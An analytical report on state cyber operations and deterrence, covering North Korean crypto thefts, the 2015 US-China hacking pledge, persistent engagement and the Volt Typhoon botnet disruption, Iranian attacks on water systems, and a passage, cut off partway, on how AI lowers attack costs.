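The North Korean group that the FBI calls TraderTraitor took about $1.4 billion from the Dubai exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI named the group within a week and asked exchanges to block its addresses, but the thefts continued. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% of the money had been frozen. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the group took nearly $300 million from another company, KelpDAO, in April 2026, and about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on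 29 October. The blockchain analysts Chainalysis attribute more than $13 billion of losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers.

The authorities did much better at freezing the money from Binance. Companies that issue some of the stolen tokens froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total (AsiaOne, *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*, 2026). The Justice Department then obtained court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money (Greig, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, 2026). Getting money back takes longer, and by 2 December Binance had recovered only $28 million (The Korea Daily, *Binance hack recovery*, 2026). The thieves still had about $3.45 billion that wasn't frozen, nearly two and a half times the Bybit haul.

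Freezing works only on tokens whose issuer can block them. The thieves converted most of what they could move into Ether, which has no issuer, so the authorities had very little time to act. The launderers used some 12,000 digital wallets on 11 blockchains and switched to a new one every 25 seconds. Investigators think they relied on ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent.

The launderers also found services that are hard to drive customers away from. More than $600 million passed through THORChain, a decentralised exchange that doesn't check its customers' identities, although some of it may have passed through more than once. The FBI publicly asked the operators of THORChain's computers to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain's co-founder replied that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. THORChain may have earned $1 million in fees from the launderers, under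 0.2% of what they moved through it. Another $342 million went through a service that mixes many people's coins to hide where they came from. The laundering has moved to other services, and it may also have slowed, since one analyst expects it to take months or even years.

Some of the pressure may not reach North Korea. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks its hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese criminal groups for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the loss from any later freeze. They may demand a bigger discount next time, which would be the cost to Pyongyang, but outsiders can't see those terms.

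Sanctions on individual launderers have been small by comparison. On 28 October, the day before the Binance theft, the US sanctioned ten people and one organisation over North Korea's disguised remote IT workers (U.S. Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). One of the Russians on the list had allegedly laundered at least $3.5 million (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). The Binance theft was 1,800 times as large. The list also included a senior employee of Alis, a North Korean company that the US had sanctioned in 2024. Sanctions imposed a day earlier couldn't have prevented a theft whose laundering the hackers had already planned, but Alis's case suggests that a sanctioned company can keep operating.

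Some critics think that sanctions make the problem worse. Trade sanctions close off North Korea's legal ways of earning foreign currency, so each stolen dollar becomes more valuable to the government. The earlier formula can show this if V, the value of a theft, is split into three parts:

V = λ × k × H

H is the amount stolen, and k is the share that reaches the government after freezes and launderers' fees. λ (lambda) is how much a dollar of foreign currency is worth to the government, relative to its worth to a country that trades freely. Sanctions on launderers lower k, while sanctions on trade raise λ. As an invented example, suppose the government used to receive 60% of a $1 billion theft and λ was 1, so V (H × k × λ) was $600 million. If measures against launderers halve k to 30% but trade sanctions double λ to 2, V is still $600 million.

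The argument is sound in theory, and North Korea's position makes a high λ believable. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the theft was worth about a sixth of the country's estimated annual output, and that US officials have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funding for its weapons programmes. But nobody can observe λ, and the growth in thefts has other possible causes, such as more skilled hackers and exchanges that hold more money.

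The argument also isn't needed to explain why North Korea steals. Suppose, as a guess, that the Binance operation cost $20 million. Even at a λ of 1, freezes and fees would have had to take more than 99.7% of the haul to make it a loss. If the launderers deliver 5% of the unfrozen money, North Korea will receive about $170 million. A higher λ may matter more to how many hackers the government assigns to theft rather than spying, and lifting trade sanctions might shift some of them to other work, but theft would remain profitable. To make it unprofitable, defenders would have to stop far more of the money in the first few minutes or make the exchanges much harder to rob.

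## The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

China's theft of American trade secrets fell sharply between 2014 and 2016, the best example so far of a major state hacking less while under pressure. During those years the United States charged Chinese officers with hacking, threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and got a public promise from China's president, Xi Jinping. But the hacking had started to fall more than a year before Xi's promise, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the pressure caused.

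### From the indictment to the pledge

On 19 May 2014 a grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398, the Chinese army unit that Mandiant had exposed as APT1 the year before. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The 31 counts covered 2006 to 2014, and the victims were five companies and a steelworkers' union.

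The charges concerned business secrets. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China, and then the emails of executives dealing with its Chinese state-owned partner. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar company SolarWorld, including its lawyers' advice on a trade case. The unit had also assigned an officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including building a secret database about the iron and steel industries. *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reports that China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

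In April 2015 Barack Obama created a new kind of sanction with *Executive Order 13694* (White House, 2015), which let the Treasury freeze the property of foreign hackers who seriously threatened American security or the economy. It also covered anyone abroad who knowingly received or used trade secrets from such hacking. This was a much more useful threat, because a large manufacturer may need American banks and customers. As an invented example, suppose a stolen design is worth $200 million to a company and sanctions would cost it $2 billion. The company should refuse the design if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 10%.

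At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's first state visit, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order. Paletta and Davis (2015), in *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft*, wrote that officials expected to target about five companies, which could lose access to American financial markets. Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, criticised the publicity and noted that the government hadn't yet decided what to do. Obama then called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. A Brookings analysis predicted that Obama would impose sanctions unless China's behaviour changed significantly and lastingly, whatever the two sides agreed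 on paper.

Obama held off on sanctions after getting the agreement in writing. On 25 September both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year, where each side could ask why the other hadn't answered its requests for help.

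The pledge left both countries free to spy on each other's governments and armed forces. It was hard to enforce, since an outsider who sees a stolen file leave a network usually can't tell whether it went to a company or an army. The sanctions order remained as a threat, and Obama told reporters that the question was whether "words [are] followed by actions".

Xi also had reasons to want a smooth visit. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he spoke of speeding up an investment treaty and easing American export controls on civilian technology. He also thanked Obama for his conditional support for including the Chinese currency in the International Monetary Fund's reserve asset. Sanctions that week would have embarrassed Xi and might have put some of these goals at risk.

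### What FireEye counted

The best figures on Chinese hacking in this period come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. It counted a compromise each time a group got into a victim's network remotely. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States. The data came from Mandiant's investigations, a monitoring service and FireEye's security products, so the counts depended on who FireEye's customers were.

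Chinese cyber espionage began to decline in mid-2014. FireEye recorded more than 70 compromises in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye also saw a separate drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye's monthly figures count all active compromises, not just new ones. The 262 compromises over 40 months average fewer than seven a month, so a monthly figure above 70 almost certainly includes many that started earlier. If hackers break in six times a month and each break-in lasts ten months, 60 are active at any time. If defenders instead find each one after two months, only 12 are active, even though the hackers break in just as often. Faster detection could therefore explain part of the fall.

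The counts for the last few months are also probably too low. Intruders often went unnoticed for months then, so many break-ins from the spring of 2016 were probably still undiscovered when FireEye published its report that June. The delay in discovery can't explain a decline that began two years earlier, because FireEye had plenty of time to discover break-ins from 2014.

Other evidence suggests that the fall was real. FireEye sold protection against this kind of hacking, so it had an interest in exaggerating the Chinese threat, yet it reported that the threat had shrunk. In 2016 it cut jobs and lowered its annual revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company told investors its incident-response projects were getting smaller and shorter.

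But many of the hackers were still working. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One packed up files on navigation software at an American technology company, and three broke into four semiconductor companies, though FireEye saw no theft there. One group stopped attacking American organisations and then broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) adds that the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky had seen more Chinese spying outside the United States, including on Russia. So American companies suffered fewer break-ins, but some of the groups responsible had only moved to targets in other countries.

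### Why the theft fell

FireEye jointly credited Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. Comparing the dates of these suggested causes with the dates of the two drops helps to tell the causes apart.

| Suggested cause | When it happened | Decline from mid-2014 | Drop before the September 2015 visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment of army officers | May 2014 | Fits | Doesn't explain a second drop |
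| Threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | Too late | Fits |
| Anti-corruption campaign | From January 2013 | Fits if it reached the hackers slowly | No obvious link |
| Army reorganisation | Early steps in 2014, main change in December 2015 | Early steps fit | Main change too late |
| Work moving to the Ministry of State Security | Visible by December 2015 | Possible | Possible |
| Better concealment | Gradual | Possible | Doesn't explain a sudden drop |

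Mandiant's report on APT1 came too early to be the direct cause. APT1 had recovered by July 2013, and FireEye was still recording more than 70 active compromises 14 months after the report. The report may have helped indirectly, because it gave American officials public support for confronting China.

The timing of the decline in Chinese commercial hacking fits the indictment much better than the agreement. Wittes (2015), in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb*, quotes a Washington Post report in which American officials said that the Chinese army had begun to dismantle its economic spying in the months after the charges. With Xi's approval, its leaders reviewed its hacking and cracked down on officers who sold stolen information to companies on the side. More than a year later, the army had not substantially returned to commercial theft. Wittes had doubted the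 value of the charges and still couldn't see why they bothered Chinese officials so much.

Xi may already have wanted to stop some of this hacking. He had been pursuing corrupt officials since early 2013, and in February 2014 he put himself in charge of a new body overseeing internet security. Officers who hacked for private customers were using state resources for their own profit, and the indictment drew the world's attention to the kind of unit where that could happen. If so, the American charges and Xi's campaign reinforced each other, and without the charges the army might have cut back later or less. But the officials who credited the indictment with the cutback worked for the government that had brought it, and they could not know what Xi would have done otherwise.

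FireEye's figures give another reason to look for causes inside China. About 30% of the compromises it found were outside the United States. If that was also true in April 2014, more than 20 compromises that month were in other countries, and the monthly total could not later have fallen below five unless hacking fell sharply there too. American pressure alone might have pushed the same hackers towards companies in other countries, whereas a general cutback by the army, whatever prompted it, would reduce hacking everywhere.

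The army's reorganisation explains the low numbers in 2016 better than it explains the start of the decline, because it merged the army's hacking units into a new Strategic Support Force only at the end of 2015. A FireEye manager told FCW that the reorganisation might have caused an "administrative lull". If so, the hackers would have returned once the new organisation was in place. McClatchy (2018) gave the end of the reorganisation as one possible reason for the renewed hacking that year.

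The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency, was still conducting significant commercial espionage in December 2015, according to officials and private analysts cited by the Post. Around the same time, CrowdStrike saw civilian agencies targeting foreign healthcare and technology firms to help Chinese industry, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Moving work from the army to the ministry would not by itself reduce FireEye's total, which included groups of every kind. The move could lower the total only if the ministry's hackers broke in less often than the army's or were harder to catch.

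The groups may well have been harder to catch. American newspaper reports collected by China Digital Times (2016) described a shift since 2014 towards fewer, more focused and more sophisticated attacks. But FireEye found no coordinated change in technique. One group used the same tools and servers against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, and another replaced many of its tools only after a report exposed one of them. It is therefore unlikely that all 72 groups learned to hide at once, though any that did would be missing from the data.

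The threat of sanctions can't have started the decline, but it is by far the best explanation for the pledge. Beijing had refused for years to admit that commercial hacking was a problem it could control, and the promise came within weeks of the reports about sanctions. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and then ran FireEye, credited the threat, the indictment and his own firm's report. The threat may also have kept hacking low for some time afterwards, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the army's reorganisation. The army's commercial theft had nearly stopped, as far as American officials could see, while China's commercial theft as a whole had slowed and partly moved to another agency.

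### How long it lasted

The APT40 case from the month after Xi's promise suggests that some theft continued from the start. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded an investigation of Chinese trade practices. A White House (2018) memorandum based on the investigation stated that China "conducts and supports" theft from American companies' networks, and it ordered tariffs in response.

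The investigation was better evidence of what China did before the pledge than after it. Most of the thefts it described, including those from Westinghouse and SolarWorld, were committed by the army before 2015, as an analysis in The Strategist pointed out. In one 2012 case, a Chinese state oil company asked military intelligence for information about American competitors to help it in negotiations. The State Department was more cautious than the trade officials. Asked that July about China's compliance, it cited their finding but said only that it was "closely monitoring" the matter, according to Inside Cybersecurity.

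By the end of 2018, experts had told Politico's Geller that Chinese hacking had resumed its previous pace as trade tensions grew, and had expanded into technology with both commercial and military uses. Christopher Porter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, said that the agreement had "definitely worked" but had set a "narrow norm", which Beijing then got around. For example, stealing a navigation system for the navy didn't break the promise, even if a Chinese manufacturer later benefited.

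For perhaps two years, then, the pledge seems to have narrowed what China's hackers stole and for whom. That is an achievement, since a company that keeps a design secret for two years may have a newer product by the time anyone steals it, but it is much less than Obama asked for. When the US charged two APT10 hackers in December 2018, an analyst quoted in Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018) said an indictment "might pause operations, but probably won't stop them".

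### Whether it could work again in 2026

In 2015, Washington made a specific demand, threatened a penalty that China's leaders cared about, and had something to offer them. The demand was easy to state because it concerned hacking to steal for companies, which the United States said it didn't do. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance had weakened Washington's case against Chinese spying in general, but they mattered less to this narrower complaint.

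The main American complaints in 2026 are harder to turn into such a demand. Salt Typhoon broke into telephone companies to spy, and the United States won't give up spying on foreign communications itself. A ban on pre-positioning in civilian power and water systems could be as specific as the 2015 pledge, but it would be harder to check because intruders waiting for a war take nothing that investigators could trace to a buyer. The United States would also have to give up the same option in China.

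The threat of penalties is also weaker than in 2015, when Chinese companies had reason to believe that sanctions were weeks away. Ten years later Washington reportedly shelved sanctions on the Ministry of State Security to protect a trade truce, which gives Beijing little reason to expect heavy penalties for hacking. The tariffs of 2018 were a heavy penalty, but the United States imposed them over several complaints about Chinese trade practices, so China couldn't expect to end them just by stopping the hacking.

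China still benefits from the truce and from access to American markets and technology. But Washington would have to make some of those benefits depend on China limiting its hacking, and so far it has done the opposite.

Xi might also find the promise harder to keep. In 2014, much of the commercial theft came from army units under his command. By 2025, American prosecutors were describing contractors such as i-Soon, which the Ministry of State Security paid for successful break-ins (FDD, *Chinese 'Cyber Mercenaries' Targeted U.S. Government Networks*, 2025). An order from Beijing would have to reach every bureau that hires such companies, and a contractor that lost those customers could still look for a private buyer.

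## Disrupting attackers' operations and retaliating in kind

A government that can't get a rival to call off its hackers can go after the hackers' own servers and networks. The United States has done this since 2018 under the doctrine of persistent engagement. Scholars proposed the doctrine because they believed deterrence could not work against everyday state hacking.

### The case against deterrence

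Richard Harknett, a political scientist who had spent time at US Cyber Command, and Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, argued in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens. In cyberspace, they argued, something is always happening, because networks are always connected and have no border for anyone to stay behind.

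In a 2017 interview with Fifth Domain, *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm*, Harknett argued that threats to hack an opponent deter less than nuclear or conventional threats. An opponent has no real answer to a few nuclear weapons, so it has to take the threat seriously. It may think it can defeat tanks or missiles, which makes conventional deterrence less stable. A hacking threat is weaker still, since the target may find and fix the flaw it depends on. Fischerkeller's *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) adds that punishing an attacker requires knowing who it is, and that skilled hackers can hide their identity. They can also do strategic damage without any single act that a government would call an armed attack.

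Harknett concluded that a defender can repel an intruder but "can't attrite", meaning that successful defence barely reduces the opponent's overall capacity to attack. He proposed that defenders take the initiative by finding their own weaknesses before others do and exploiting their opponents' weaknesses. Most of that work would be resilience and defence, with counter-attacks when necessary.

If defence can't wear an opponent down, it isn't obvious why disruption would. The doctrine's supporters partly avoid this problem by measuring success differently. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* argues that the doctrine shouldn't be judged by whether it changes the adversary, because states have good reasons to keep hacking whatever anyone does. This position is consistent, but it means attacks could continue for decades without counting against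 the doctrine.

Cyber Command adopted the idea quickly, and it now also hunts for intruders on allies' networks. In *Transparent Cyber Deterrence*, Tate (2022), a US Army officer, cites a Defense Department report of more than 2,000 operations to defend the 2020 elections. Tate also cites an intelligence finding that, unlike in 2016, Russia made no persistent effort to get into election systems in 2018, and counts this as deterrence. It may be, but 2018 was a midterm election, which probably mattered less to Moscow than a presidential one.

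### Denial aimed at the attacker

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who had both served on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to design a national cyber strategy, replied to the sceptics in 2021. They agreed that the nuclear model of punishment fits hacking badly, but argued that deterrence by denial could still work if governments directed it at the attackers' own operations as well as improving defences at home.

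The model for disrupting attackers' operations is conventional war, where a defender deters an invasion by persuading the attacker that it can't win quickly or without heavy losses. The equivalent against hackers is to break up their networks of servers, find intruders in allies' systems and publish the hackers' tools before they can use them. This lowers p, the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, and raises C, its costs.

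The operations are much the same as those Harknett and Fischerkeller wanted, but Borghard and Lonergan predict a different result. If they are right, some hackers will decide not to attack because they expect to lose their equipment, so attacks should fall. Deterrence requires hackers to expect the disruption in advance. A service that loses a network by surprise has been stopped by good defence, and only its next decision can show whether the loss deterred it.

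### Whether friction builds up

The doctrine's best-known critic is Jason Healey, who helped create the first US military cyber command in 1998. In 2018 he asked how long it would take for more aggressive operations to bring adversaries back towards accepted behaviour, and how anyone would know if they were failing. Otherwise, he warned, the Pentagon could always reply that it was "almost there". Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, return to those questions after eight years. (This is Jack Snyder, not the Glenn Snyder who distinguished denial from punishment.)

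The dispute can be described as one about feedback. Under negative feedback, a change sets off a response that reverses it, as in a thermostat, so friction from disruption would build up until the hackers do less. Under positive feedback, each response makes the next one larger, so disrupted hackers would retaliate or try harder, and the other side would do the same. A Columbia University (2022) brochure on this research lists dozens of such dynamics and warns that academics tend to pick some and ignore others.

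Healey and Snyder find no obvious fall in hostile activity since 2018, and they say the consequences of hacking campaigns keep getting worse. Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no adversary that backed down. They concede that the command may have had secret successes, but argue that a string of these would not amount to the stability it promised.

This is strong evidence against the claim that disruption would bring stability, but much weaker evidence that disruption has no effect. Attacks might have grown faster without it, and nobody can tell how much faster. It also isn't evidence that disruption provoked attackers, since hacking was already getting more aggressive before 2018.

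### Taking away Volt Typhoon's routers

The disruption of Volt Typhoon's botnet, a network of hijacked devices, left an unusually good public record. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that got into American infrastructure, sent its traffic through old home and small-office routers, many of them in the United States, so that an intrusion seemed to come from an ordinary American address. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates from their makers.

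In December 2023 a court allowed the FBI to access hundreds of these routers remotely. After testing its commands on the same models, the FBI deleted the malware and blocked each router from contacting the devices that controlled the botnet. The fix was temporary because restarting a router removed the block, and the original weakness remained.

Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, were watching the hackers' servers at the time. Most of this timeline comes from their paper *KV-botnet*.

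| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2023 | The hackers start a new control server and attack about 171 NetGear devices |
| 6 December | A judge signs the first FBI warrant |
| 8 to 11 December | The hackers spend about 19 hours trying to reinfect devices and contact 3,045 of them |
| 12 and 13 December | Lumen blocks traffic to the control servers |
| 8 and 12 January 2024 | Lumen blocks the replacements |
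| Mid-January | The scanning part of the botnet is down from about 1,500 devices to 650 |

The hackers had normally added about 100 devices a month. In four days they targeted a third of the NetGear firewalls of one type that were visible on the internet, and Black Lotus Labs estimates that they reinfected about 21%. The new server and the first wave of attacks came a day before the warrant, so the hackers may already have been rebuilding for some other reason. But the wave on 8 December was 12 times as large as the first, which fits well with a response to the FBI's action.

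By the end of January the KV cluster, the part of the botnet that carried the group's most valuable traffic, had stopped working. The scanning part, called JDY, had been inactive for 15 days, apparently because its operators were busy trying to save KV. The disruption set the group back, though mostly in time and cover. The routers had cost the hackers almost nothing, and there are plenty more like them. Cleaning them also did not remove Volt Typhoon from the power and water companies it had already entered.

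The group was soon active again. SecurityWeek reports that in August 2024 it used a zero-day in software that internet providers run, apparently to steal passwords for their customers' networks. In September the security firm SecurityScorecard saw a related cluster routing traffic around the world, using some of the same router models. By June 2026, JDY had more than 1,500 devices again. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* describes its spread from two Cisco models to equipment from at least seven manufacturers. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated bodies. The KV cluster was *stopped*, but Volt Typhoon was at most *slowed* for some months and then *moved* to other devices.

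The United States has since disrupted two more Chinese systems. In September 2024 it took down a botnet of more than 200,000 devices despite the operators' attempts to stop it, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. Two years later it seized internet domains used by QTFY, a group at a private Chinese company that supplied China's army and Ministry of State Security with hidden routes and scanning. Uren (2026) calls this a cycle of discovery, disruption and rebuilding in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*.

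Whether this cycle hurts the hackers depends on how quickly it repeats. The botnet taken down in 2024 had run for 52 months. If a replacement took six months to build and also ran for 52 months, the hackers would be without a network for only about 10% of the time. To keep them without one for half the time, investigators would have to find and break each replacement within six months of its launch. QTFY had worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018.

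Suppliers like QTFY make it easier for hackers to recover from disruption. Black Lotus Labs' *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes QTFY as a provider whose scanning and hidden routes many hackers can reuse, so no group has to rebuild alone. Sharing a supplier also means that breaking it disrupts all its customers at once. But seizing a domain doesn't delete the nearly ten years of internet scans that QTFY had collected.

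### Spying and pre-positioning under pressure

The same rate of eviction does more harm to pre-positioning, where attackers gain access in advance for wartime sabotage, than to espionage. A saboteur who loses access before the war starts has nothing, while a spy expelled after a year keeps the secrets already stolen. To estimate the difference, suppose that defenders have a fixed chance each month of finding and permanently expelling an intruder, and that a crisis comes after two years.

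| Chance of eviction each month | Chance that the access survives two years | Average months of spying in those two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 19 |
| 5% | 29% | 14 |
| 10% | 8% | 9 |

An increase from 2% to 10% halves what the spy collects but cuts the saboteur's chance of being ready by almost 90%. Hunting for intruders inside infrastructure is therefore a much better response to Volt Typhoon than the espionage record suggests.

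The saboteur can respond by breaking into many places or by waiting. With ten separate footholds that each have an 8% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one survives is about 56%. A government that plans to start a war knows roughly when it will need the access, so it can instead send its hackers in shortly beforehand, if it still has the means to do so quickly.

Threats of punishment also work differently against spies. *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, an academic roundtable, sets out the view that most state hacking is a continuation of espionage, so neither side can win a final victory. Governments that spy expect to lose agents and equipment, and they replace them. A threat to retaliate for pre-positioning in a water system is easier to justify, since spies have little to learn there. But Healey and Snyder point out that the US military also seeks access to critical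 Chinese infrastructure to prepare for war, so Beijing would have grounds to call the threat hypocritical.

### Threats in a war game, and threats made in public

In the Tantalus war game, threats deterred players from cyber attacks about as often as from conventional ones. This is the best evidence that Harknett went too far when he told Fifth Domain that cyber operations "preclude deterrence". Threats to *launch* a cyber attack were less effective than nuclear threats. Booth and Reddie infer that players believed in the cyber capability but feared it less, though almost any threat would seem weak compared with a nuclear one.

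The players' willingness to back down supports the case for threatening hackers with sanctions or military force. It gives little support to persistent engagement, which mostly involves acting without making threats. Because the players seldom tried threats against hacking, Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting a useful tool. But a real hacking unit, unlike a player, may never hear the threat, or may hear it after two years of work on the target.

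Tate proposes that after a counter-attack, the United States announce which activity provoked it, what it hit and what the effect was, so that other hackers would know what to expect. But as Booth and Reddie note, revealing a cyber weapon teaches the opponent to block it. Tate answers that the government already declassifies a surprising amount for indictments and could describe results without describing methods.

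Tate's evidence comes from operations against criminals. One in 2020 cut the activity of Trickbot, a criminal botnet, by 68%, and a European-led one in 2021 cut infections by Emotet, another botnet, by 80%. The FBI also seized $2.3 million of cryptocurrency from DarkSide, the gang that attacked the company running the Colonial fuel pipeline. All three later recovered to some degree, but Tate says they operated on a smaller scale. Losing servers reduces a gang's income, but members of a military unit would still get their salaries. Tate accepts that reprisals probably won't deter all espionage.

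### Iran's attacks on water systems

In July 2026, with the United States and Iran at war, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The worst effect there was in Braham, where officials asked residents to use less water for a few hours. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) says that officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. Some operators elsewhere lost control of their equipment, and water pressure fell. The hackers reportedly also shut down a British power plant for four days in August and attacked American electricity and telecoms networks in September.

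Musheno (2026) describes the attacks as "months in the making" in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by the security company Palo Alto Networks on the group the company blames for targeting American water utilities. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens. By 2026 it could rewrite the instructions in industrial controllers and show operators false readings. It ran more than 65 rented servers at six European hosting companies. It never needed a zero-day, because the controllers were open to the internet.

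Threats of punishment are weaker against a country already under attack, because it can expect much of the harm whether it hacks or not. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, thinks hacking has propaganda value for Iran and is unlikely to provoke additional bombing by the United States. Threats did not stop the attacks, but Uren thinks Iran had calibrated them to unsettle Americans about an unpopular war without killing anyone, since deaths might have united the country against Iran. The group was able to falsify readings, which suggests that it could have done worse, so restraint is a more likely explanation for the limited harm than incompetence. If so, fear of the consequences made the attacks less severe but did not prevent them.

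Blocking the attacks would have been cheap by comparison. Uren notes that officials mainly advised the utilities to take the controllers off the internet and set strong passwords. But the United States has 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people and have hardly any security staff. A federal pilot project in Texas gives some of them free testing and tools from a dozen companies, but no money for staff to make the repairs. In *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, Jones (2026) reports growing support for stricter oversight and more funding.

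In *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*, Adam Segal and Ferren (2026) warn against treating Iran as the main danger. They argue that the Iranian attacks reveal how vulnerable American networks are but not the full scale of the threat, and that the United States needs a strategy to counter the leverage China has gained in cyberspace. China is harder to deter in one respect, because its access is more valuable while unused. But it isn't at war with the United States and still has trade and peace to lose, so a threat that depends on its behaviour could deter it in a way that no threat could have deterred Iran in July.

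### Private companies as disrupters

In August 2026 the White House issued a memorandum that lets vetted American companies carry out specified surveillance operations against foreign criminal organisations. The government must approve each operation in writing. Baldoni (2026) supports the principle in *Fighting AI with AI* because companies own much of the relevant technology and governments would waste money copying it.

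Baldoni would let companies take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as cutting off an account, but would require a government's permission to enter anyone else's system. Lumen's part in the Volt Typhoon case would be allowed under this rule, because Lumen only stopped its own network from carrying traffic to the hackers' servers.

The programme's supporters mainly want more capacity to act against cybercriminals. Uren observes that the FBI and Cyber Command had too many other priorities to pursue most criminal gangs, and thinks the memorandum could change that. But the memorandum doesn't explain who will choose the targets. In *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, Geller (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the official in charge of cyber policy, argues that letting companies help deter cybercrime will benefit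 all Americans. Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, wants government and industry to create safeguards before such partnerships expand.

The programme covers criminals and not governments, so it matters for state hacking mostly in borderline cases. But the two are hard to tell apart from outside. QTFY is a private company that works for the Chinese army, and Russian intelligence has hired criminals. An American firm could break into a server it thought belonged to a gang and find that it was part of a state operation. The US government would then be responsible, because it had approved the break-in in writing. Approval also takes time, and Volt Typhoon's operators were rebuilding within two days of the first warrant.

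### How likely escalation is

Healey and Snyder worry most that rivals disagree on what counts as an attack, with each side seeing its own moves as acceptable and the other's as treacherous. US intelligence concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he thought Washington was behind the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, and the Olympic doping scandal. The interference then led to more aggressive American policy. Healey and Snyder are also uneasy about a change in American aims. Earlier commanders seemed content with a balanced competition, while the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber now says the United States "must dominate the cyber domain".

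Before persistent engagement became doctrine, Harknett argued that restraint had been the most escalatory policy because it encouraged rivals to become bolder. Rivals did become bolder under restraint, but by Healey and Snyder's account they have continued to do so under persistent engagement, so the trend doesn't show which policy is more escalatory.

Cases of escalation are scarce. An earlier Chatham House assessment found no evidence that the doctrine had contributed to significant instability, though it cited critics who called the doctrine very high-risk and a French commander who worried about aggressive American operations. Booth and Reddie also think cyber operations may be less escalatory than people first feared. Healey and Snyder's own example of a hacking dispute that escalated dates from before 2018.

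Eight years without a serious conflict is only modest evidence that the doctrine won't cause one. Even if it had a 5% chance of causing one each year, there would be a 66% chance of seeing none in eight years. Healey and Snyder add that the great powers have avoided fighting one another directly for reasons unrelated to hacking, and that the calm may not last if those reasons weaken.

The risk also differs greatly between operations. The FBI cleaned routers on American soil with a court's permission, and the hackers' only known response was to try to regain control of them. Healey and Snyder's example of a severe reprisal is an attack on the home network of China's intelligence headquarters. The public record does not show how Beijing would respond to such an attack.

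## How AI changes the cost of attacking

AI has made parts of a hacking operation much cheaper since 2025. The biggest saving is in skilled labour, which according to Slayton was most of the cost for both attackers and defenders. AI saves much less on an operation that needs a spy inside a factory, so the saving depends on the state's goal.

### Which costs fall

The cost of an operation, C, consists mainly of skilled labour, tools, infrastructure such as servers and domains, computing power, and the risk of exposure. Some operations also need a human source, physical access to a building, or a way into a network that has no connection to the internet.

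| Part of the cost | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Much cheaper, because one person can supervise work that used to take a team |
| Tools | Cheaper to write, and cheaper to rebuild after defenders detect them |
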